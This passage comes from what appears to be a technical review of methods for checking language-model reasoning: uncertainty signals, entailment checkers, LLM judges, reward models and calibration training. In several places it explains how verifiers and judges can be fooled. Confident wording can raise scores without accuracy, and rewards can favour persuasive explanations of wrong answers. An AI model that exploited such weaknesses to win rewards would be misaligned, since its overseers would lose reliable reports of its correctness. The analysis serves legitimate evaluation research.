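On GSM8K, the best AUROC reached 0.801 after 300 tokens, so a user could in principle stop a failing trace early and start again. However, ordinary models may have nearly finished a grade-school problem by then, so a test on traces with thousands of tokens would be more convincing.

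Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less as they went on. (The paper's discussion section describes the slope the other way round, which conflicts with the analysis.) The third measure, however, was lower for wrong answers when applied to the final answer. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that these answers were closer to the training data. A simpler possibility is that the model gave wrong answers little probability for most of the trace. The gradient of the answer's probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the measure tends to be small when p is small.

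One example shows how hard it is to use these curves to find a particular mistake. Qwen3 had to work out how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another. It correctly calculated probabilities of 50% and 25%, but then gave their ratio, 200%, instead of the difference, 25%. Its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding average when it chose the ratio. But its uncertainty also peaked before any visible error, and the largest peaks came at the start of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading.

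### Why mathematics gives more away

Xiong and colleagues suggest that correctness in medicine and science depends more on knowledge that doesn't show in the surface features of the text. One of their examples illustrates this. The model correctly answered a science question with "a swallow" but also claimed that bats lay eggs. Replacing "bats" with "swallows" would make the claim true but barely change the length, hedging or digits, and the sentence would still be the same type of step.

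Mistakes in mathematics are more likely than false medical facts to have visible effects on the reasoning. In a multiple-choice problem, a wrong calculation often produces a number that isn't among the options. The model may then recalculate, try another method or question the problem, which adds length and backtracking. A false medical fact can lead to one of the options without any of these detours.

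But formal problems don't always provide such cues. ProntoQA's puzzles have clear logical rules, yet the uncertainty profiles predicted correctness at close to chance for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

These classifiers share the main weakness of word overlap because they measure the form of an explanation rather than its truth. They are weaker in one respect, since they don't compare the explanation with a source as the overlap score does. Token probabilities go beyond wording and may reflect a model's doubts about a claim, but they can't be expected to reveal a mistake the model makes confidently.

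### Phrases that signal confidence but not accuracy

A model's confidence can follow its wording in ways that have little to do with whether its answer is right. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions from five datasets. After each reasoning trace they added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability of the option the model chose as its confidence. They then used the phrases in the traces to predict this confidence and, separately, whether the answer was right.

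For a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the analysis lists the 40 words and short phrases most strongly associated with high confidence. These include "looking", "options hmm" and "answer wait let" (common words are left out). All 40 had a weight of zero in the model that predicted accuracy, though a phrase with zero weight may still be related to accuracy if other phrases carry the same information. Some hedges were informative about accuracy. In the traces of Nemotron, a reasoning model from Nvidia, "alternatively" was associated with both lower confidence and lower accuracy.

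Other phrases mainly identified the topic. "Km upstream", "selling price selling price" and "Pythagorean theorem" were associated with low confidence in the Qwen model. They appear in mathematics problems, while much of the data came from reading comprehension. If a model is less accurate in mathematics, a classifier trained on such a mixture can get a good AUROC by recognising the subject, even if it can't tell right solutions from wrong ones within it.

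Ozaki and colleagues also tested whether the phrases cause overconfidence. They told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence and had it answer again. ECE fell in seven of the nine models. But telling the models to use the phrases also lowered ECE in five of the nine, so some of the improvement probably came from changing the prompt rather than from avoiding the phrases.

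The largest improvement in ECE was also misleading. When a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output avoided the phrases, its ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%, about the level of guessing. The AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.691 to 0.528, so its confidence was nearly useless for telling which answers were correct.

Training a classifier on correct labels does not directly encourage it to give higher scores for phrases that signal only confidence. The risk of rewarding confident wording is greater if a developer replaces those labels with the model's own confidence, or trains the model to get high scores from the classifier. The model could then learn to sound like its successful traces without solving more problems.

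Benchmarks that test whether a checker can find the first wrong step could have a similar flaw. If the marked steps tend to be longer or come at a particular point in the solution, a classifier can find many of them without following the argument. Comparing the checker with a classifier given only each step's position and wording would show how much of the checker's score depends on these clues.

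### New models and new tasks

None of these studies trained a correctness classifier on one group of models or tasks and tested it on another. Xiong et al. and Grünefeld et al. fitted a separate classifier for each combination of model and question set. Zoumpoulidi et al. pooled data from seven models, but all seven were in both the training and test data.

The indirect evidence suggests that transfer between models would be difficult, because the same feature can mean different things in different models. The word "correct" was associated with higher confidence in Nemotron and lower confidence in Phi-4. Grünefeld and colleagues found that uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in Llama 3.1's right traces than in its wrong ones, but they found the reverse in the reasoning models.

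The features can also change when the same model is given a different task. In Li and colleagues' data, Qwen3-32B spent 10.5% of its tokens on verifying when it solved olympiad-level problems and 55.9% on the much easier GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1's share fell slightly, from 10.2% to 8.2%. A classifier that had learned the normal amount of verifying from the harder problems would misjudge many of Qwen3's traces on the easier ones.

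A classifier that gives long traces lower scores can be misleading even on a new version of the same model. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 9,897 tokens per olympiad-level problem, and a version trained to reason more briefly used 2,437. The classifier would give the second version higher scores even if its answers were no better.

These methods are hard to apply to many commercial models because users see the final response but not the full trace. The final response leaves out most of what the step-type classifiers rely on. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that evaluating made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces but only 5.4% of those in the final responses.

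## Entailment models as checkers

Entailment models predict whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). This lets them test directly whether one statement supports another, while an explanation's length and wording can only hint at problems. Many use the same three labels as E-SNLI: true, false and neither.

### Two checks on one explanation

In the photographer example, a factuality check uses the source as the premise and each sentence of the explanation as a hypothesis. The source describes Yelena Yemchuk as Ukrainian, so the sentence that calls her Croatian fails.

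A consistency check uses the explanation as the premise. The hypothesis combines the question with the model's answer: "The photographer who made the artwork for 'Crestfallen' is Croatian." The explanation entails this hypothesis, so the wrong answer passes the check.

The table shows what a perfect entailment model would find for four wrong answers.

| Explanation | Answer | Factuality check | Consistency check |
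|---|---|---|---|
| Yemchuk made the artwork and is Croatian | Croatian | fails | passes |
| Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808 | Atzerodt is older | passes | fails |
| Arnljot Berg is a French photographer | the artwork's photographer is French | passes | fails |
| McDaid is Croatian (from the planted paragraph) | McDaid is Croatian | passes | passes |

The Berg explanation fails the consistency check only because the hypothesis includes the question. The explanation would pass if the hypothesis were just "someone is French". Neither check can catch the McDaid error, because the source is wrong.

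If an explanation passes both checks, the answer follows from the source. A checker could skip the explanation and compare the answer with the source directly, but the explanation helps when the answer depends on several facts. For example, no single sentence in the source gives the nationality of the person who made the artwork. An explanation can state the two facts needed, and a checker can test each against the paragraph it comes from.

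Ye and Durrett's human labels were less strict than this logic, since at least 28 wrong answers on HotpotQA passed both checks. Some of these answers may have relied on an altered paragraph. For others, the readers may have accepted a gap in the reasoning that a strict entailment model would reject.

### Testing answers against source sentences

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, took the direct route and used no generated explanations. Their method has five steps:

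1. A question-answering model picks a short piece of the source text as its answer.
2. A second model turns the question and answer into a statement. "Who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*?" and "Ted Danson" become "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*."
3. A third model rewrites the source sentence that contains the answer so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "The series" with "The series *The Good Place*".
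4. An entailment model estimates the probability that the rewritten sentence supports the statement.
5. A logistic regression with two weights, fitted on 100 questions, combines this probability with the first model's confidence.

The third step would help with "Crestfallen", because a rewritten sentence can contain both the track's name and its artwork credit.

Chen and colleagues first tried an entailment model trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, without any question-answering data. They tested it on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The model rejected 78.5% of the answers to these unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to the answerable ones.

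Whether those rates are good enough depends on how common bad answers are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the system answers the other 950 correctly. The entailment model would reject about 39 bad answers and 166 good ones.

Combining the two scores avoids such hard decisions. When the system answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, adding the entailment score raised the average F1 across five question sets from 81.6 to 87.1.

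Used alone, however, entailment models trained only on standard data ranked answers much worse on average than the question-answering model's own confidence did. SQuAD 2.0 and SQuAD-Adv were exceptions. Both contain questions or passages with small, deliberate mismatches, which an entailment model is well suited to detect.

To improve the entailment model, Chen and colleagues retrained it on pairs made from about 191,000 answers to real Google searches. The retrained model ranked answers about as well as the original confidence did, and the two combined did better than either alone. But the researchers labelled a pair as entailed whenever the answer was right, even if the sentence didn't support it, so the model was partly learning to predict correctness.

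### Right answers without support

The entailment model rejected the correct answer that Ted Danson plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, because the source sentence doesn't identify his character, Michael, as the bad guy. It describes Michael only as introducing a woman to a "Heaven-like utopia he designed".

Chen and colleagues examined 300 errors by their best entailment model, 100 from each of three question sets. The table adds up their counts.

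| Cause | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the entailment model | 109 | 26 |
| Source doesn't support the answer | 67 | 0 |
| Support is elsewhere in the passage | 31 | 0 |
| Faulty conversion or rewriting | 13 | 5 |
| Answer acceptable but marked wrong | 0 | 49 |
| Total | 220 | 80 |

In 116 of the 300 cases, the entailment model's verdict was arguably correct. It rejected 67 answers that the source didn't support. One was that John von Neumann developed the central processing unit, when the source sentence mentioned only a paper he had distributed. The model also accepted 49 reasonable answers that the dataset marked wrong. The 67 rejections would suit a user who wants evidence for every answer, but they would remove right answers for a user who doesn't need evidence.

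### How often explanations entail their answers

In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) used an entailment model to check consistency. They prompted PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to annotate a passage with what words such as "she" refer to. PaLM then quoted a sentence from the annotated passage as its explanation and gave an answer.

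The "honest student" is a smaller model trained on PaLM's outputs, keeping only explanations that led to approximately correct answers. The student has to choose its explanation first and then answer from it without access to the rest of the passage.

The next table gives results on QuoRef, whose questions require readers to work out who or what a passage refers to.

| Model | Explanation entails answer | Answer exactly matches reference |
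|---|---|---|
| Student, with notes | 64% | 68.2% |
| PaLM, with notes | 47% | 50.6% |
| PaLM, without notes | 36% | 57.9% |

The student was the most consistent and the most accurate of the three. But adding notes made PaLM more consistent and less accurate, so a higher entailment rate doesn't necessarily mean more right answers. The entailment rates were closer together on SQuAD, at 81%, 76% and 75.5%.

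Eisenstein and colleagues tested the entailment model by pairing answers with explanations from other questions, and it accepted fewer than 1% of these pairs. This shows that the model doesn't accept everything. But unrelated explanations are easy to reject, so the test doesn't show how well the model handles an explanation that is on topic but misses a necessary fact.

They also compared the student's answers with those of a model that read the full passage. On QuoRef, the two models agreed on 74.2% of questions. The full-passage model was right on 88.0% of the questions where they agreed and 58.3% of those where they disagreed. Ranking answers by the full-passage model's own probability still gave a better trade-off between coverage and accuracy on QuoRef, while on SQuAD it was nearly equal to using agreement.

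### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation can pass a consistency check just by repeating the answer, because every statement follows from itself. InstructGPT's explanation did this in the E-SNLI example of the two people outside a truck. Any reasoning trace that ends with "so the answer is 12" also entails the answer 12, whatever comes before.

Deleting the last line of a trace removes the most obvious repetition of the answer. Some mentions have to stay, because a good explanation about Yemchuk must include the fact that she is Ukrainian.

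An explanation that merely repeats a wrong answer can pass the check only if the checker relies on consistency alone. A factuality check limits this problem, because checking such an explanation against the source amounts to checking the answer itself, as Chen and colleagues did.

Researchers have developed several measures that discount leaked answers. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measure simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer. An explanation leaks if the second model can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. They calculate simulatability separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two results with equal weight.

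Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and improve the second model's accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 reduce it by 5 points. The ordinary average is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 5 = 27 points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, giving (35 − 5)/2 = 15 points. The adjusted score measures a whole set of explanations, so it can't be used to accept or reject a single answer.

*REV*, by Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2023), can score a single explanation. It compares the explanation with a "vacuous" one, which merely joins the question and answer into a sentence. If r is the explanation, b the vacuous sentence and y the answer, the score is

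REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

An explanation that only restates the answer adds nothing to b, so its score should be close to zero.

*RORA*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), tries to make this kind of score harder to inflate. A small model first finds the words that give the answer away. The method then generates versions of the explanation with those words changed, and trains an evaluator to make predictions that don't depend on them.

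All three measures assess whether an explanation adds information to the answer, but not whether that information is true. A detailed but false argument for a wrong answer can still score highly, so a checker would also need to test factuality.

### Word overlap inside entailment models

An entailment model may have learned a version of the word-overlap score. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out. In half of its 30,000 sentence pairs, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. For example:

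- "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced".
- "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept".

Every hypothesis in HANS would get a perfect overlap score. BERT, then a leading language model, did well on ordinary test pairs after training on MNLI. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but much worse than guessing when it didn't. MNLI contains few pairs with high overlap and no entailment, so a model can do well on it without learning to tell overlap from entailment. BERT's HANS results improved greatly when McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to the training data.

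The evidence on newer models is less direct. The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) still describes reliance on surface patterns, but the experiments it cites for this used BERT. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists shallow heuristics as a known weakness of entailment models, but only as background.

Larger models have become less dependent on word overlap. On PAWS, the set of sentence pairs with swapped words, the entailment model in *TRUE* did far better than a measure of word overlap. Overlap may still have smaller effects, and developers guard against them. In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) combined an entailment model with a language model that first checks that the source text is about the right person or thing. They added this step because they expected off-topic texts with matching words to mislead the entailment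 model.

### Tests on reasoning steps

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of check on the same explanations. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 chains of thought from three language models. Annotators labelled whether Wikipedia passages supported each factual step and whether each logical step followed from the previous ones.

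The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Random guessing would score about 45 in either column. The T5 model is an entailment model trained on several standard datasets, and the others are language models prompted with up to eight examples.

| Checker | Supported by the source | Follows from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model (11B) | 88.4 | 47.3 |
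| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM (540B) | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The entailment model was the best at checking steps against a source, despite being much smaller than PaLM and GPT-3, but it was barely better than guessing on logical steps. Eisenstein and colleagues used a very similar T5 model to measure their consistency rates. Their explanations were mostly quoted sentences that contained the answer, so the task was closer to the one in the left column, but the rates may still be somewhat unreliable.

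The T5 model was also poor at separating contradicted steps from steps that merely lacked support. With three labels, its score fell to 55.0, compared with 70.7 for PaLM-2-L. This distinction matters because a lack of support is weak evidence of an error. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that only 19 were false. For the others, the retrieved passages were usually irrelevant or required extra knowledge.

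Rejecting every chain with an incompletely supported step would have ruled out 77.3% of all chains, though only 18.5% contained a logical error. REVEAL's main test also leaves out the 18% of chains on which annotators disagreed, so checkers may do worse in practice.

Small entailment models also have difficulty with longer premises. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, put together ten datasets, most of which have premises of several sentences. On samples of 100 items from each, RoBERTa trained on entailment data averaged a macro-F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.73 for people.

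RoBERTa's average combines very different results. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset like those it had trained on, it scored 0.92 to GPT-4's 0.86. On RACE, which uses reading-comprehension passages from school exams, it scored only 0.41 to GPT-4's 0.68. On Entailer, a set of short explanations written by people, it scored 0.87 to GPT-4's 0.80. A small model can therefore check consistency when the argument is simple, even though REVEAL's logical steps were too hard for the T5 model.

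Sanyal and colleagues then fine-tuned Flan-T5-xxl, an open model with 11 billion parameters. Their better method trains it on pairs of hypotheses for the same premise. If h has more support than h′, the loss is

max(0, s(h′) − s(h) + m)

where s is the model's entailment score and m is the margin by which h should win. (The paper's formula has the two scores the other way round, which would reward the wrong order.) On the full datasets, fine-tuning raised macro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.78, almost level with GPT-4's 0.79.

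They also used this model to discard inconsistent explanations before taking a majority vote among sampled answers. This improved accuracy by 6% on average over three question sets, but by only about 1.7% for ChatGPT, the strongest of the four models that generated the explanations. Stronger models write fewer inconsistent explanations, so the check has fewer to remove.

A 2026 test was less favourable to small models. Ji and colleagues had people label 181 steps in which Qwen2.5-7B searched for evidence and reasoned about it. A step had a "gap" if the evidence didn't support its claim, and 59% of the steps had one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on steps with gaps and the accuracy on steps without them, so chance is 50%. MiniCheck is a small model built to check claims against documents.

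| Checker | F1 for finding gaps | Balanced accuracy, published | Balanced accuracy, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa entailment model | 61.7 | 49.7 | 54 |
| MiniCheck | 67.3 | 51.5 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.1 | 44.4 | 63 |
| *StepGap* (both kinds of model) | 72.0 | 60.6 | 65 |

The last column is recalculated from the published precision and recall. Of the steps GPT-4.1-mini flagged, 69.2% had gaps, compared with 59% of all steps, so the published figure, which implies that it did worse than chance, can't be right. The recalculated figures are approximate, but they suggest that GPT-4.1-mini alone did nearly as well as the combined method, while the two small models were close to chance.

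The F1 scores are no more encouraging. A checker that flagged every step would score about 74, higher than any method in the table.

DeBERTa may have done poorly partly because it received all the evidence at once. In the combined method, a language model first picks out a quotation of 5 to 20 words, and the entailment model compares the claim with that quotation. Chen and colleagues shortened the premise for the same reason. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* also reports that entailment models perform worse when evidence spans several sentences.

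Long reasoning traces make this problem worse. *LCoT-GV* (2026) splits a trace at words such as "So" and "Wait", then uses an entailment model to link steps that support or contradict each other. A second network learns to predict from these links which steps are correct, so the entailment model's outputs are evidence rather than final decisions.

### Entailment checking without fine-tuning

Ye and Durrett expected that strong enough entailment models could assess explanations across many tasks without fine-tuning, and suggested that a prompted language model might also be able to assess them. REVEAL largely supports their view for checking a short statement against a short passage. The T5 model beat every language model in the test without any training on REVEAL.

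For consistency, they were right about language models but too optimistic about standard entailment models. With only a few examples in its prompt, PaLM-2-L scored 30 points higher than T5 on REVEAL's logical steps. Chen and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues both had to train their smaller models on question-answering data to get competitive results. A separate entailment model may also become less necessary as small language models improve. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) argues that simple prompts are enough to make small language models competitive at entailment.

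Ye and Durrett did not replace the overlap score in their calibrator with an entailment score, so we don't know how much that would have helped on their questions. But even a perfect factuality check would have missed about half of the errors on HotpotQA.

Better detection of unsupported steps may not help identify wrong answers if right answers contain such steps just as often. In Ji and colleagues' test, *StepGap* flagged at least one step for 56 of the 69 questions that Qwen got wrong and for 12 of the 13 that it got right.

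## Language models as judges of explanations

On REVEAL, prompted language models were much better than an entailment model at deciding whether a reasoning step follows from earlier ones. They can also apply criteria that entailment labels don't cover, such as whether a calculation uses the right quantities. Researchers use them as checkers in three ways:

- a separate judge scores the explanation against a rubric;
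- a verifier, which developers have trained on labelled solutions, scores each step or the whole trace;
- the answering model re-reads its own reasoning and states a confidence.

### A rubric for support

In *CoRA*, Xiong and colleagues wanted a model to be confident only when its explanation supports its answer. Their judge receives a multiple-choice question, the explanation and the chosen option, but not the correct answer. It grades the explanation on eight axes, and a weighted sum of the grades gives a support score, Q, between 0 and 1.

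| Axis | Share of Q |
|---|---|
| Format validity | Q is 0 if there is no readable answer |
| Task understanding | 15% |
| Evidence grounding | 22.5% |
| Inference coherence | 15% |
| Answer bridge (link from the reasoning to the chosen option) | 18.75% |
| Structure | 3.75% |
| Correctness of the facts or the computation | 12.5% |
| Application to the case, or setup of the quantities | 12.5% |

The judge can also subtract a penalty for severe structural failure or unsupported reasoning.

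Q measures correctness as well as support, because one axis grades whether the science, medicine or arithmetic is correct. The judge may also receive background knowledge, and it is instructed to use its own. A judge that can work out the right answer may therefore give a lower score to an explanation for a wrong one. This helps users find wrong answers, but it makes Q harder to interpret.

The weights also allow a fluent explanation with a false fact to score well. If it gets zero for factual correctness and full marks for everything else, Q is 0.875 without a penalty. If the judge also gives it zero for evidence grounding, Q is still 0.65.

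### Rewards for supported and unsupported answers

Xiong and colleagues compare Q with the model's confidence, C. They compute C after the model has written its explanation, as the probability of the chosen option's letter relative to the other letters. An alignment score combines the two and subtracts a penalty for any mismatch:

T = 0.6Q + 0.4C − 0.6 max(C − Q, 0) − 0.4 max(Q − C, 0)

The penalty is larger when confidence exceeds support. T can't go below 0 or above 1. The training reward is then

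R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 max(C − Q, 0)

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next table applies this formula to hypothetical answers with a confidence of 0.95.

| Answer | Q | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, supported | 0.9 | 0.89 | 1 + 0.178 − 0.005 = 1.173 |
| Right, unsupported | 0.4 | 0.29 | 1 + 0.058 − 0.055 = 1.003 |
| Wrong, supported | 0.9 | not used | −0.190 − 0.005 = −0.195 |
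| Wrong, unsupported | 0.4 | not used | −0.190 − 0.055 = −0.245 |

Being right affects the reward far more than being supported. Either better support or lower confidence would raise the reward for an unsupported answer. At a confidence of 0.4, the unsupported right answer would receive 1.08 and the unsupported wrong one −0.08.

The formula also gives a small bonus for a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. The training algorithm samples eight responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight are wrong and equally confident, it reinforces the ones the judge rated as best supported.

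### High support scores for wrong answers

Xiong and colleagues report that their training reduced the average gap between confidence and support by up to 26.51%. No single comparison in their tables matches this figure, and some show larger reductions. For example, the gap for Gemma 2 on the medical questions in MedQA, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, fell 67%, from 0.183 to 0.060.

Most of that fall came from higher support scores. Gemma's average Q rose from 0.81 to 0.94, while its accuracy rose only from 51.8% to 55.6%. Its accuracy and ECE imply that its average confidence stayed at about 98%. Average confidence and support were now close, but both were far above accuracy.

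The published averages also put a lower limit on the average score of wrong answers. Before training, Ministral 3 answered 65% of the MedQA questions correctly, and the Llama judge's average Q was 0.949. Even if every right answer had a Q of 1, the wrong answers averaged at least (0.949 − 0.65)/0.35 = 0.85. The table gives the same calculation for the other judges and for MathQA, where Ministral's accuracy was 79.4%.

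| Judge | MedQA: average Q | MedQA: minimum average for wrong answers | MathQA: average Q | MathQA: minimum average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.949 | 0.85 | 0.976 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.888 | 0.68 | 0.965 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.813 | 0.47 | 0.945 | 0.73 |

A judge may give a wrong answer a high score because it shares the answering model's misconception, or because it followed its instructions and graded how well the explanation supported the answer. We can't tell which from these figures, but they do show that a score of 0.85 from the Llama judge is no reason to trust an answer from Ministral.

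The choice of judge can also change which training method looks better. With the Llama judge, the gaps for Ministral and Qwen2.5 on MedQA were smaller after *CoRA*'s training than after training that rewarded only right answers. With the other two judges, the gaps were larger after *CoRA*'s training, although one of those judges, GPT-OSS, had supplied the support scores during training. On MathQA, *CoRA*'s training reduced the gap most for every model with all three judges.

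Xiong and colleagues did not compare the judges' scores with human ratings and did not report how well Q ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Verifiers for steps and whole solutions

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution. A process reward model scores each step, so its developers need to know which steps are correct. They can pay people to label the steps, which is expensive, or have a model finish the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer, which takes a lot of compute.

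A generative verifier outputs its verdict as text, often after writing a critique. The simplest version prompts a model with "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

A verifier's critique can be as unreliable as the explanation it assesses. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analyses the mistakes of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to reason about a claim before accepting or rejecting it. The model sometimes accepted claims because they shared words with the source, a weakness it shares with the overlap score. It also mishandled negation and produced confident reasoning with no basis in the source. In other cases it was too strict and rejected a claim because the source didn't explicitly support every part.

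A program can check some steps, such as arithmetic, more reliably than a language model can, but these steps are only part of a solution. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) extracts the equations from a model's solutions to mathematical problems and checks them. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.741. It could not do much better because 67.1% of the failed solutions contained no false equation. When the model had followed a wrong plan, the detector flagged its solutions less often than it flagged correct ones.

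### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) is a common test of whether a verifier can find mistakes in mathematical reasoning. The verifier reads a step-by-step solution and must identify the earliest wrong step or say that every step is correct. Only the earliest error counts because later steps can follow validly from a false premise, which often makes their correctness debatable.

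The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and olympiad problems, in which people marked the locations of any errors. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the exact step with the error, and the share of correct solutions that it clears. A verifier that locates 60% of the errors and clears 90% of the correct solutions scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 72%. A verifier that flags every solution scores zero because it clears none of the correct ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the same definition of F1.

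*Verify to Amplify* (2026) separates two kinds of mistake. A verifier makes a soundness mistake when it places the first error too late or misses it entirely, and a completeness mistake when it places the error too early. Missed errors matter more to a user who wants to avoid wrong answers, since false alarms mostly lead the user to reject right ones.

The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in the first *ProcessBench* results, process reward models often did worse on hard problems than language models simply prompted to criticise each step. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about as good as GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

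By late 2025, most reasoning models could tell whether a *ProcessBench* solution contained an error. *OPV* (2025) reports F1 scores above 90% on this task, which is easier than locating the error. It attributes the high scores partly to the solutions coming from older models, which made more elementary mistakes. The problems also have definite final answers, which makes them easier to check than proofs.

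*OPV* introduces a harder benchmark, on which most open reasoning models struggled to locate errors. The models had high recall but low precision, which the paper interprets as a failure to detect errors. The paper therefore seems to count correct solutions as the positive class. If so, the models accepted too many faulty solutions, as did the 2026 models that read the physics solutions. A 32-billion-parameter verifier, trained for this task over several rounds, did better than much larger models.

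Detailed labels still seem to matter for locating mistakes. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a model predicts whether the solution is still valid after each step, and the first step with a score below 0.5 counts as the error. This method scored 9.2% higher than an ordinary process reward model trained in the same setting. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level training data, did best overall. A model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very poorly.

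The first step that looks wrong may also not be the one that caused the problem. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a mistaken step can seem plausible until its consequences appear. For example, a solution might assign a length to the wrong side of a triangle in step 2 and get a negative area in step 7. A verifier that flags step 7 correctly rejects the solution, but restarting from that step would leave the mistake in step 2 uncorrected.

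Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, present the same problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asks verifiers to find the first mistake in a record of an agent's actions. It separately tests whether they can detect a failure and whether they can locate it, which is useful because detection alone is enough to reject a result.

### One-Token Verification

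In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate whether a model's reasoning is correct without using step labels or written critiques. As a model generates a solution, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. The researchers add a special token, which reads these stored results, and a small set of weights that are active only during checking. A small network then turns the token's output into a score between 0 and 1. One check takes about as much computation as generating one token.

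The training data consists of solutions with known final answers. At token t of a solution with T tokens, the target score is

cₜ = 0.5 + (y − 0.5)t/T

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The target starts at 0.5 and moves steadily towards the outcome. Halfway through a right solution it is 0.75, even if the model is on a false path that it will later abandon. The score therefore estimates whether the solution will succeed, but it doesn't directly identify mistakes.

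The scores near the end of a solution were the most useful. Zhuang and colleagues used them to weight votes among 128 solutions by Qwen3-4B to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Averaging the score over the whole solution gave 75.9% accuracy, barely better than the 75.4% from an unweighted vote. Averaging over only the last 100 tokens gave 82.1%, and also discarding the lower-scoring half gave 83.3%.

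### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model that states its confidence after reasoning can take into account any difficulties it had. But it may be more confident simply because it has produced an argument for its answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, concluded that chain-of-thought prompting can worsen calibration. With four worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-30B's expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.28 on four sets of reasoning questions and 0.05 to 0.19 on four text-classification tasks. Because the tasks differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing an explanation.

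One example shows that confidence can grow with model size even when the answers stay wrong. The question is what someone who is curious but blind and paralysed would do, and the expected answer is "analyse". The 7B, 13B and 30B models all answered wrongly, with confidences of 0.50, 0.87 and 0.97. The 30B model's explanation was that such a person "can go somewhere to see things".

These models are long out of date, but the *CoRA* results show similar overconfidence in 2026. Ministral's accuracy and ECE on MedQA imply an average confidence of about 97%, although it answered only 65% of the questions correctly. Once a model has written an argument for option B, "B" is a very likely next token whether or not the argument is sound.

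Training can greatly reduce this problem. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence in words before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first estimate is the share of the model's sampled attempts that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if that particular attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. For both, the reward falls as the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target grows.

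The next table compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained to state its confidence only before reasoning, one only after answering, and one at both points. The two that state it once both learned from the share of successful attempts, so they differ mainly in when they state it. For the version that states it twice, the figures describe the second estimate. All the training questions were mathematical.

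| Confidence stated | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | GPQA (science): ECE | GPQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.387 | 0.553 | 0.130 | 0.606 |
| After only | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.218 | 0.622 | 0.121 | 0.840 |
| Both | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.082 | 0.809 |

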